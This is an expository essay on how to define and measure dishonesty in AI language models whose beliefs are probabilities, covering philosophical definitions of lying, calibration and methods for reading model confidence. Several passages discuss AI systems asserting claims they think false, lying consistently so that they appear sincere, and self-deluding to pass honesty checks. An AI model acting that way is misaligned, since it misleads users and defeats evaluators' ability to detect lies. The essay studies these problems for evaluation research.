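# Defining dishonesty for AI systems whose beliefs are probabilities

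## The question and the concepts it needs

A lie is usually defined as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. This definition is hard to apply to AI language models, because a model can treat a claim as 30%, 51% or 80% likely to be true and still state it as plain fact. Philosophers of language already know this problem from studying human speakers. People who train and test AI systems now face it too, because they cannot apply the instruction "the model should not be dishonest" without knowing which of those statements it forbids.

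Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a museum is open on Monday, and the assistant answers, "Yes, it is open." The assistant might give this same answer whether its confidence that the museum is open is 0.1, 0.4, 0.55, 0.8 or 0.97. The answer looks like a lie at 0.1 and obviously isn't one at 0.97, but intuitions weaken quickly between those values.

Philosophers call such a number a credence, a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The answer is a bare assertion, a claim stated as fact with no hedge, number or emphasis. The question is how low the credence behind a bare assertion can be before the assertion is dishonest.

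### Where the standard definition stops

Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* says that, at the core of the standard definition, a speaker lies only if the speaker explicitly says that p and believes p to be false. These conditions are not enough, since someone who says "What a lovely day" in a downpour meets both without lying. Marsili adds that the speaker must genuinely assert the claim and so take responsibility for its truth. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) also requires an intention that the listener believe the claim, though Marsili reports growing agreement that lying doesn't need one. Most of these complications don't arise in the museum case, because the user wants to know and the assistant gives a straight answer. Whether that answer is a lie therefore depends on the condition that the speaker "believes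 p to be false".

Marsili tests those words on a political leader who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If the leader thinks this is certainly false, the announcement is a lie. If the leader thinks it is probably false, or is simply uncertain, the definition gives no clear verdict, because the leader neither simply believes the claim nor simply disbelieves it. The assistant at 0.1 is also in the "probably false" position, since it gives the museum one chance in ten. Yet few people would excuse it, which suggests that "believes false" in ordinary use covers high confidence as well as certainty. The definition doesn't specify how high that confidence must be, so it can't sort cases at 0.4, 0.55 and 0.8.

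AI researchers already use definitions of dishonesty that disagree about such cases. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, gives a judge model instructions that define a lie as a statement the assistant believes to be false and exclude factual errors. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026), a logical framework for artificial agents, counts an assertion as dishonest whenever the speaker does not believe it. An assistant at 0.55 plausibly believes neither that the museum is open nor that it is closed. If so, its answer is dishonest under the formal rule but not a lie under the judge's instructions. The judge gives a score from 0 to 10, but this measures its own uncertainty about whether the assistant lied and does not record the assistant's degree of belief. Several philosophers have tried to resolve such cases with a probability cut-off, but they disagree about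 where to set it.

### What a bare assertion expresses

An utterance is insincere when the state of mind it expresses differs from the one the speaker has. Marsili writes that sincerity is "measured against the mind, not against the world." Someone who asserts that walruses are mammals expresses the belief that they are, and is sincere if they have that belief, whether or not it is true.

Whether the assistant is sincere then depends largely on what "Yes, it is open" expresses. If it expresses outright belief, sincerity is all or nothing, and we need to specify the credence at which belief begins. If it expresses high confidence, say 0.95, then the assistant with credence 0.8 is slightly insincere and the one with credence 0.1 is grossly insincere. Marsili favours a graded view, on which a claim is a clearer case of lying the more confident the speaker is that it is false.

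Credence is also distinct from firmness of delivery. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to rate their belief in each answer they had just given (how likely it was to be correct) and their commitment to it (how firmly they could defend it if challenged). Asking for a false answer lowered reported belief more than reported commitment. In one set of ethical scenarios, the belief reported by one model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1. When human readers compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. So a model's tone is probably a poor measure of its credence, even though it influences whether people follow the answer.

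As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, it is controversial whether models have beliefs or make assertions. One response is to weaken the definition of lying so that it doesn't require inner states. Another is to look inside the model for states that function like beliefs. Williams and colleagues cite work by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, according to which a state can be more or less belief-like. This scale is separate from credence, so a state might be only weakly belief-like, in that it barely affects what the model does, and still encode a confidence of 0.97.

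### Lies, mistakes, misleading truths and carelessness

An assistant that assigns probability 0.97 to the museum being open can still be wrong, perhaps because a pipe burst on Sunday night and the museum shut. Its answer is then false, but the mistake is honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and honestly passes on one of their rare wrong calls.

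An insincere statement can also turn out to be true. Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.03 to the museum being open but says it is open, and the museum happens to have opened for a holiday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a Jean-Paul Sartre story in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied under the standard definition, and Marsili cites studies in which ordinary speakers also call insincere but true statements lies. A test that equated lies with false statements would get both museum cases wrong.

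Suppose an assistant has read a notice that a museum is closed this particular Monday, but tells a user, "The museum's website gives Monday hours of ten to five." The sentence is true and the assistant's credence in it is close to 1, yet the user goes to the museum and finds it closed. Marsili and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguish misleading truths like this from lies. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, still count them as dishonest, which fits the ordinary use of "dishonesty" to cover more than lying. Comparing a model's credence with the literal sentence cannot detect this kind of dishonesty.

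Carelessness is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in the opening hours it gives, based on an old guidebook, but could have checked the current hours in a second. It believes what it says. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "negligent falsehood" for a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They let the acceptable probability of falsehood vary with context, and say that a claim more than 50% likely to be true may still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. The term would therefore cover the unqualified answer given at 0.55.

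Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also take the listener's stakes into account. In their example, Norma has read a weather report and reasonably believes that it will not rain. Bob asks her because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Norma knows that some of her beliefs are wrong, and that Bob would not want to stake his safety on evidence like hers. If she tells him flatly that it won't rain, she falls short of full honesty. If he only wants to know whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, the same answer is fine. The idea is attractive for people but hard to apply in a test, because the same sentence at the same credence would be honest to one user and less than honest to another, and the evaluator would need to know why each of them asked.

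### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches the speaker's beliefs. To handle uncertainty, they define the honest answer as the one the speaker considers most probable. On a yes-or-no question, the museum answer is therefore honest if the assistant gives it a probability of 0.55 and dishonest if it gives it 0.4. When there are more than two possible answers, the honest one can be an answer the speaker thinks is probably wrong. For example, if the user asks when the museum closes, and the assistant gives 0.3 to five o'clock and less to every other time, "five o'clock" is the honest answer. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the question asks for a best guess. A user might instead be asking what the assistant believes outright, or what its credences are, and then the definition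 of an honest answer has to change.

Evans and colleagues call a system "undeluded" if it believes only true things. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and its beliefs are all true. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, once a system is capable enough and has information that settles the question, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Honest and truthful answers can differ when the evidence doesn't settle the question, as in the museum assistant's case.

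Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. It can only be judged over a batch of answers. Suppose six of ten museums are open on Monday, and three assistants each say of every museum, "It is open," and give their confidence as a percentage.

| Assistant | Credence in each claim | Stated confidence | Honest about its credence | Calibrated | True claims |
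|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 90% | yes | no | 6 of 10 |
| B | 0.9 | 60% | no | yes | 6 of 10 |
| C | 0.6 | 60% | yes | yes | 6 of 10 |

Assistant A is overconfident but states its actual confidence. Assistant B understates its confidence, perhaps because training rewarded modest percentages, and the percentages it states happen to match how often its claims are true. Assistant C is honest and calibrated, though four of its ten claims that a museum is open are false. Faithful calibration is agreement between the confidence a system expresses and its own credence, and A and C have it but B does not. Checking stated percentages against opening hours cannot distinguish B from C. Distinguishing them requires measuring credence independently of what the assistant says.

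AI researchers use "honest" in different ways. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use it to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, but allow that an honest system can be mistaken. On a plain reading, A would fail that standard.

### Grading a credence

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a credence by its distance from the truth. The best known is the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on verifying probability forecasts. For a yes-or-no claim it is

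(credence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. An assistant that reports 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the museum is open and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is closed. By its own lights it should expect 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

If the assistant's credence is 0.8 and it reports 1, its expected score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse than the 0.16 it expects from reporting 0.8. Reporting 0.6 also gives 0.20. In general, a speaker with credence c who reports r expects a score of (r − c)² + c(1 − c), which is smallest when r equals c. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and Friedl and colleagues describe a literature on the shape that a reward must have for a forecaster to do best by reporting its actual credences. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct "open" or "closed" and 0 for a wrong one, an assistant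 at 0.55 and an assistant at 0.97 both do best by saying "open", and the user cannot tell them apart.

### Why anyone needs a definition, and what it has to settle

Developers name honesty as a goal. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted by Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, calls honesty "a core aspect of our vision for Claude's ethical character". Bengio and colleagues go further and base a safety argument on honesty. Their system honestly predicts, among other things, how likely an output is to cause harm, and a guardrail withholds the output when the predicted risk is too high. Such a system would be dangerous only if it repeatedly understated risks in a coherent pattern, which they argue training is unlikely to produce. For a design like this, reporting a risk of 0.4 as 0.1 could matter as much as an outright falsehood, but a definition based only on belief and disbelief may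 not cover it.

Not everyone accepts that honesty is the right target. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness, partly because an evaluator can check it without settling what a model believes, and partly because a system held only to honesty could gain by coming to believe convenient falsehoods. MINT's *Book Chapter*, a notice of a chapter by the philosopher N. G. Laskowski, presents the opposing view that conversational systems should be honest and not merely truthful. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues answer Evans and colleagues by widening the definition of dishonesty, so that a system that deludes itself to pass an honesty check counts as carrying out a dishonest plan. But they also doubt that honesty ensures safety. An honest system can lack other values, and they think the word "honest" applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons, which would exclude the predictor that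 Bengio and colleagues describe. These disputes depend largely on what each side means by "honest".

Someone writing a definition for the museum assistant has these decisions to make:

- Which measure of credence to use. The figure of 0.55 could come from the model's own report, from the probabilities it assigns to words, from repeated answers to the same question or from its internal activations, and these can disagree.
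- Which account of the fault to adopt: a cut-off on credence, the expected effect on the accuracy of the user's beliefs, or a rule about the standing (knowledge, certainty, belief) that a speaker needs in order to assert something.
- How to treat "It's probably open" at 0.4, or "It's definitely open" at 0.8.
- What training should reward. True answers, accurate reports of credence and a well-placed "I don't know" are different targets, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.
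- What an evaluation should count, including whether a true answer given at 0.1 goes down as a lie, and whether the result is a yes or no for each answer or a matter of degree.

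## Measuring how confident a system is

To judge whether "Yes, it is open" was dishonest, an evaluator needs to estimate the museum assistant's credence. Researchers have five main ways to do this, and each has serious weaknesses.

### Probabilities in the output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Suppose the user asks, "Is the museum open on Monday?" The model gives 0.40 to "Yes", 0.04 to other affirmative openings such as "Sure", 0.36 to "No" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.20 to everything else. If the evaluator takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, the figure is 0.40, which leaves out "Sure". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, instead add up all the ways of assenting and all the ways of dissenting,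 and define

credence in p = assent ÷ (assent + dissent)

which here is 0.44 ÷ 0.80 = 0.55. The choice of formula alone moves the assistant across a cut-off of 0.5.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that any such formula works. Some of the discarded 0.20 belongs to words like "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim, and they see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one credence. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave hedges out so that they can check separately whether a model's hedges match its credence, which seems a fair reply. Keeling and Street's other objection is harder to answer. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" mean the same thing, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability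 after each, so anyone using the formula has to choose one wording arbitrarily.

The text before an answer can greatly change the probability a model assigns to it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The score averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, so rescaling one set of scores would not reproduce the other.

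Token probabilities can also reflect how easy a sentence is to write. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and recorded the entropy at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. High entropy was a fair sign of fabrication, and recording it added only about 2.4% to the computation. The pattern reversed for citations, where the models produced invented references fluently, at lower entropy than real ones. The method also requires a provider that exposes token probabilities, and Mason and Anand report that the industry is moving towards exposing less.

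A related method, P(True), avoids the problem of many possible wordings. In the version described in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the evaluator shows the model the question and its own full response, asks whether the proposed answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to the option that stands for "true". This requires a second pass through the model. It measures the model's judgement of a finished answer, which may differ from whatever led it to give that answer. It also offers little protection against lying, since a model that deliberately gives a false answer may then mark it true.

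### Repetition and self-report

An evaluator without access to probabilities can estimate confidence by asking the same question many times. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) defines confidence in an answer as the fraction of independent samples that match it. If the assistant says "open" in 11 of 20 runs, its confidence in that answer is measured as 0.55. More runs take more compute, and the evaluator also has to decide which answers count as matching.

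The reading depends heavily on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. If a model gives "open" 0.55 and "closed" 0.45 at temperature 1, it outputs "open" about 88% of the time at temperature 0.1 and always at temperature 0. Keeling and Street suggest using temperature 1, the usual setting in training, without excluding unlikely tokens. But they add that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match credences. One reason to expect that they sometimes won't is that a person who thinks it 55% likely that the museum is open, and has to choose, will say "open" every time, so 20 identical answers are compatible with a credence barely above one half.

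The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. A typical prompt shows the model its answer and requests a confidence from 0 to 100, which is then divided by 100. This works through any chat interface, but small models use the scale badly. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated confidence at the top of the scale for 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right. Mason and Anand's four models did worse, because they tended to state higher confidence in fabrications than in sound answers. Kim and Kang found that when they supplied the answer themselves, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

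Larger models can do much better, at least when the prompt contains the evidence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven frontier models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and asked for probabilities that have an exact right answer. The average errors were equivalent to roughly 8 to 17 percentage points near the middle of the scale. Those models clearly weren't just reporting the maximum. But this task is closer to calculation than to the museum question, where the assistant relies on what it remembers. The result therefore doesn't show that a frontier model's "90% confident" is reliable when it is about a remembered fact.

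### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict something from the activations of a larger one. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to compare how well a model's activations predict its accuracy with the confidence the model states. They worked with three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each question 50 times to find how often the model got it right, then fitted a linear probe to predict this success rate from activations recorded before the answer begins. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate itself without solving the problem.

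Each linear probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 meaning they are the same and 0 meaning they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy and stated-confidence probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Single directions can mislead, so Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional subspaces and found them almost as far apart as random ones. When the prompt asked for an answer and a confidence in the same reply, the directions for "high confidence" and "high accuracy" pointed in opposing ways, with a similarity as low as −0.63, compared with a high of +0.26 when the model only rated itself.

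For each question, Miao and Ungar then shifted the model's activations along the confidence direction until its stated confidence matched the probe's estimate. They say this improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but their results table for mathematics problems shows a wider range. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama (a factor of 4.0), from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral (10.6) and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen (3.4).

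They conclude that the model has the right information and fails to report it. This does not necessarily show that the model is dishonest. Their accuracy probe was trained on an answer key, so it estimates how likely the model is to be right, which may differ from how likely the model thinks it is to be right. Assistant A in the earlier table has a credence of 0.9 but is right six times in ten, so a good accuracy probe would read 0.6. Steering A to say "60%" would turn it into assistant B, which misreports its credence.

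Probes take little compute to run once fitted, but they require access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples, and they can pick up the wrong property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) tested a probe that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probe had learned something other than truth.

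### How far the methods disagree

Cacioli compared several confidence readings using the same model and trivia questions. The scores below give the chance that a correct answer receives a higher reading than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Reading from Gemma 3 4B | Score | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 | 1 pass |
| Entropy of the first token | 0.701 | 1 pass |
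| Probes, depending on layer and position | 0.619–0.837 | 1 pass, after training |
| Correct answers in 10 samples | 0.999 | 10 passes and the answer key |

The 0.999 relies on the answer key, because Cacioli counted how many of the ten samples were correct. Plain agreement among samples would not do as well, since a model that makes the same mistake ten times still has perfect agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested plain agreement using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19, but the uncertainty was too wide to rank them. None was reliable enough by itself to decide when the model should decline to answer.

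These scores measure only whether a reading puts right answers above wrong ones. A test of dishonesty with a cut-off also depends on the reading's value, such as whether it is 0.4 or 0.6. A method could give every right answer a higher reading than any wrong one and still place them all above 0.9. Accuracy is also only an indirect check on credence. No experiment so far compares these readings with a model's actual credence, because nobody has an independent way of knowing it.

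### Whether the readings are credences

Keeling and Street argue that when scientists attribute credences to language models, they usually mean it literally, since these scientists say they want models that report their own confidence honestly and are not merely calibrated. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive. A probe may show that activations carry information about truth without showing that the model stores a degree of confidence in each claim. Even if models have credences, the usual methods might not track them.

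Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the model's internal states are defective if they predict the text badly. They also conclude that further training for truthfulness can make truth the standard for those states. On their account, the museum assistant would probably have beliefs.

Paying by a proper scoring rule, which can draw out a person's credence, doesn't settle the matter. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, one can promise a language model the same payment in a prompt, but it can't collect, and nobody knows whether it would care. They propose looking for an internal representation that meets four standards:

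- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and survives rewording.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing output.

Miao and Ungar did not show that the accuracy direction meets the standard of use. They changed the model's statements by intervening on the confidence direction, so the model evidently uses that direction. They read the accuracy direction but did not intervene on it, so the model might contain that information without using it. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that the accuracy direction is the model's real credence, or that the stated figure is a misreport.

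*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats probe readings as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim, without assuming a single hidden credence behind them. A definition of dishonesty could perhaps do the same and name the measure it relies on. "Dishonest" would then mean dishonest by that measure, so two evaluators using different measures could disagree about the same answer without either being mistaken.

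### Credences that don't add up

The simplest test of coherence is whether the values for p and not-p sum to 1. Suppose the assistant gives 0.6 to "the museum is open" and 0.6 to "the museum is closed". With a cut-off of 0.5, it could honestly assert either one, whereas if it gave 0.4 to each, it could honestly assert neither. Hofweber and colleagues treat the sum as a norm for rational believers and leave it out of their definition of credence, so a model that breaks it still has credences, though irrational ones. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it means that the value for not-p can contradict a verdict reached by applying a cut-off to the value for p.

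*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes asking a model for related probabilities in separate chats from asking for them all in one. The single chat is the weaker test, because the model can see its earlier answers and make the later ones fit them.

Frontier models mostly pass the simple test. Potash, who used separate calls, found that values for p and not-p summed to 1 almost everywhere. The trouble appeared when a judgement depended on something unstated. Suppose the assistant has its Monday hours from a website that may or may not be well maintained. It gives 0.6 to "well maintained", 0.8 to "open" if so, and 0.3 to "open" if not. It should then give "open" a probability of

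0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

If a system gives a credence of 0.45 in a claim when asked directly, but a credence above 0.5 when asked another way, it has two credences in the same claim. Whether it is judged dishonest then depends on which question the evaluator asked.

Potash measured such gaps in log-odds, ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), where 0.1 equals about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On the hardest items, which joined several claims and described the reliability of sources only in words, it reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku. The gap in the museum example is 0.61. Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, so an evaluator can use incoherence as a warning sign without knowing the true answer.

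Passing coherence tests proves little by itself. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a system that faces questions with three possible labels and assigns probability 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to its negation. Its answers are coherent but give the user no information about which label is correct.

### Lying and changes of context

A more basic problem with using a model's answers to measure its credence is that the model looks more sincere the more consistently it lies. Suppose an assistant has some internal state that favours "closed", but says "open" almost every time anyone asks. The formula of Hofweber and colleagues gives it a credence in "open" close to 1, so the answer counts as sincere. They acknowledge that their definition captures only "revealed belief" and will not work for models that have learned to answer contrary to what they believe. Repeated sampling has the same weakness,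 and so do P(True) and stated confidence if the false answer carries over to them.

One remedy is to measure credence in a neutral conversation, where the model has no reason to lie, and compare it with what the model says under pressure, as the MASK benchmark does. This assumes that the credence stays the same between conversations, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* how that assumption can fail. They gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) saying that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini identifies itself as Gemini in a neutral conversation, so its claim to be Qwen looks like a lie. But it was very hard to talk out of the new identity, whereas a simple request to stop role-playing almost always ended its more far-fetched personas. It also gave up the Qwen identity more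 readily when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues infer that the original prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, which would make its claim false but sincere.

Role-play can make it unclear whether a model has a belief at all. A model that plays a guard and assures the president that all documents are safe may be writing fiction, with no belief about any documents. Smith and colleagues suggest that language models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals. They also note that a purely conversational model takes few actions that its words can be checked against. If a person says the museum is open and then stays at home, that is some evidence that they don't believe it, but a chatbot only produces more text. Software agents may be easier to judge because they also run programs and use tools.

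For the museum assistant, this suggests measuring credence as close as possible to the conversation in which it made the claim, with the same documents and instructions in view. Doing so lowers the risk of measuring a credence the assistant didn't have when it made the claim, but raises the risk that an assistant that lied in the conversation will repeat the lie when its credence is measured. Reading credence from the assistant's internal states could in principle avoid both problems, but a probe fitted on honest answers in neutral settings would need testing on lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label.

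### The margin of error

Suppose an evaluator measures the assistant's credence in "the museum is open" in three ways and gets 0.42 from stated confidence, 0.55 from token probabilities and 0.71 from repeated samples. If a definition counts an assertion as dishonest when credence is below 0.5, then asserting that the museum is open is dishonest by the first measure but not by the other two. Neither a majority vote nor the average, 0.56, is a good way to decide, although the assertion would not count as dishonest under either. Averaging removes error when the methods measure the same thing and err independently, and these three may be measuring different things: how the assistant habitually describes itself, which words it prefers and how it chooses answers.

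It is better to give each reading a margin. Suppose earlier tests suggest 0.10 either way:

| Reading | Range | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.32–0.52 | above | no verdict | below |
| 0.55 | 0.45–0.65 | above | no verdict | below |
| 0.71 | 0.61–0.81 | above | above | below |
| All three | 0.32–0.81 | above | no verdict | below |

A cautious rule is to judge the system dishonest only if the whole combined range lies below the cut-off, to clear it only if the whole range lies at or above the cut-off, and otherwise to return "no verdict". On the same readings, the system is cleared at a cut-off of 0.3 and judged dishonest at 0.9, but there is no verdict at 0.5. The ranges around 0.42 and 0.71 in the table don't overlap, so either a margin of 0.10 is too small or the methods aren't measuring the same quantity.

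Part of the margin comes from wording, and the evaluator can shrink that part by averaging answers to several wordings of the question. In log-odds, 0.55 is only 0.20 from the cut-off of 0.5, while 0.42 is 0.32 away and 0.71 is 0.90 away. When Potash asked the same question in three wordings, the gap between direct and worked-out answers had a standard deviation of 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.34 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.64 for Haiku. Direct answers may well vary less. If they varied as much, the evaluator would need 3 wordings for GPT-6.1 Sol, 12 for Opus and 41 for Haiku for an average reading of 0.55 to be two standard deviations above 0.5.

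Averaging over different wordings of a question doesn't reduce errors that persist across them. Potash found the same average gap, 0.26, in GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM's gap was mostly scatter, which averaging would reduce. More of Gemini's persisted across wordings, so further questions would only give a more precise estimate of an inconsistent judgement. Differences between methods are also likely to persist, and Kim and Kang's shift from 0.149 to 0.732 is far larger than any margin in the table.

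"No verdict" is therefore right when the range still straddles the cut-off after the evaluator has averaged out the noise, when the values for p and not-p support opposite verdicts, or when the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant was role-playing or had changed its mind. It doesn't clear the assistant, and an evaluator who counts such cases as honest will understate how often the system lies. The evaluator can still reach a verdict in clear cases. If the three readings were 0.05, 0.12 and 0.24, even a margin of 0.20 would leave them all below 0.5, and the assistant that said "Yes, it is open" would have asserted something it took to be probably false.

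## Fixed cut-offs for how unlikely a claim must be

The simplest rule for the museum assistant would set a minimum credence and count any bare assertion of a claim below it as a lie. Philosophers have proposed four conditions that work this way, or nearly so. Under all four, someone who asserts a claim while certain it is false meets the insincerity condition for lying. The conditions differ over most of the range between certainty that a claim is false and full belief in it.

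### Four conditions, from narrow to broad

In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili returns to the political leader who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, and gives the leader a credence in that claim of 0, 0.25, 0.4 or 0.75. The numbers only rank the cases, but they separate the four conditions well.

The standard condition, that the speaker outright believes the claim is false, is the narrowest. Read strictly, it counts the leader as lying only at a probability of 0. Marsili thinks the leader lies at 0.25 too, and *Lying more or less*, another philosophical paper on the definition of lying, also finds the condition too strong. A looser reading of "believes false" would include such cases but leave the cut-off unspecified.

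In 2006, the philosopher Thomas Carson proposed a broader condition, that the speaker must believe the claim is "false or probably false". If "probably" means a confidence of at least 0.75, as Marsili assumes for the sake of argument, a speaker meets this condition when their credence in the claim is 0.25 or less. The leader at 0.25 and the assistant at 0.1 now count as lying, but the leader at 0.4 still doesn't.

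Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, objects to that last verdict with another case. Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead. Niels knows how much Erwin loves the cat and says no, although he is 0.6 confident that it is dead. Niels thinks his answer is more likely false than true, so there is reason to call it a lie, and excusing him because 0.6 falls short of "probably" would be arbitrary. The objection depends on what "probably" means, because Carson's condition already covers Niels if "probably false" just means "more likely false than true".

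Marsili's own proposal, the comparative insincerity condition, makes that reading explicit. A speaker is insincere if

credence in not-p > credence in p

When the two credences sum to 1, this puts the cut-off at 0.5. The leader lies at credences of 0, 0.25 and 0.4 but not at 0.75. The museum assistant lies at 0.1 and 0.4 but not at 0.55.

Carson's weaker condition is the broadest of the four, requiring only that the speaker does not believe the claim to be true. It also covers the leader at 0.75, if thinking that Iraq probably has the weapons falls short of believing that it does. Marsili thinks this is too broad. In Marsili's view, the announcement at 0.75 misrepresents how confident the leader is, and may mislead people, but it isn't a lie. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it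 without qualification are lying. Carson wrote that he knew of no decisive reason to prefer either of his conditions to the other.

The table shows how the four conditions apply to "Yes, it is open" if outright belief begins at 0.95 and outright disbelief therefore begins at 0.05.

| Condition | Credence that makes it a lie | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it false | 0.05 or less | no | no | no | no | no |
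| Believes it at least probably false (Carson) | 0.25 or less | lie | no | no | no | no |
| More confident it is false than true (Marsili) | below 0.5 | lie | lie | no | no | no |
| Does not believe it true (Carson, weaker) | below 0.95 | lie | lie | lie | lie | no |

These rows cover only the credence condition. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2010 book *Lying and Deception*, Carson's full definition also requires that the statement be false and that the speaker "warrant" it, which means promising or guaranteeing, at least implicitly, that it is true. An assistant plausibly offers that guarantee when it gives a straight answer to a straight question. But if the museum was in fact open, Carson would not call the answer a lie, whatever credence the assistant had in it.

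### Where belief begins

The top and bottom rows of the table depend on the 0.95 cut-off, which is arbitrary. Both conditions use the ordinary notion of belief, so applying them to a system with credences requires a rule for converting credences into beliefs. The best-known rule is the Lockean thesis, on which believing a claim means having a credence in it at or above some threshold t. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) trace the idea to John Locke and its modern development to Richard Foley.

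On this thesis, a speaker with credence c in a claim

- believes it if c ≥ t,
- disbelieves it if c ≤ 1 − t,
- and otherwise does neither.

The choice of t therefore changes the cut-offs at both ends of the table. If t is 0.95, the cut-off is 0.05 on the standard definition and 0.95 on Carson's weaker condition. If t is 0.75, the cut-offs are 0.25 and 0.75, so the answer at 0.1 is a lie even on the standard definition, and the answer at 0.8 isn't one even on Carson's condition. As t falls towards 0.5, both cut-offs approach Marsili's. So much of the disagreement about the museum assistant is about what belief is, and someone with a low enough threshold for belief has little reason to care which condition to adopt.

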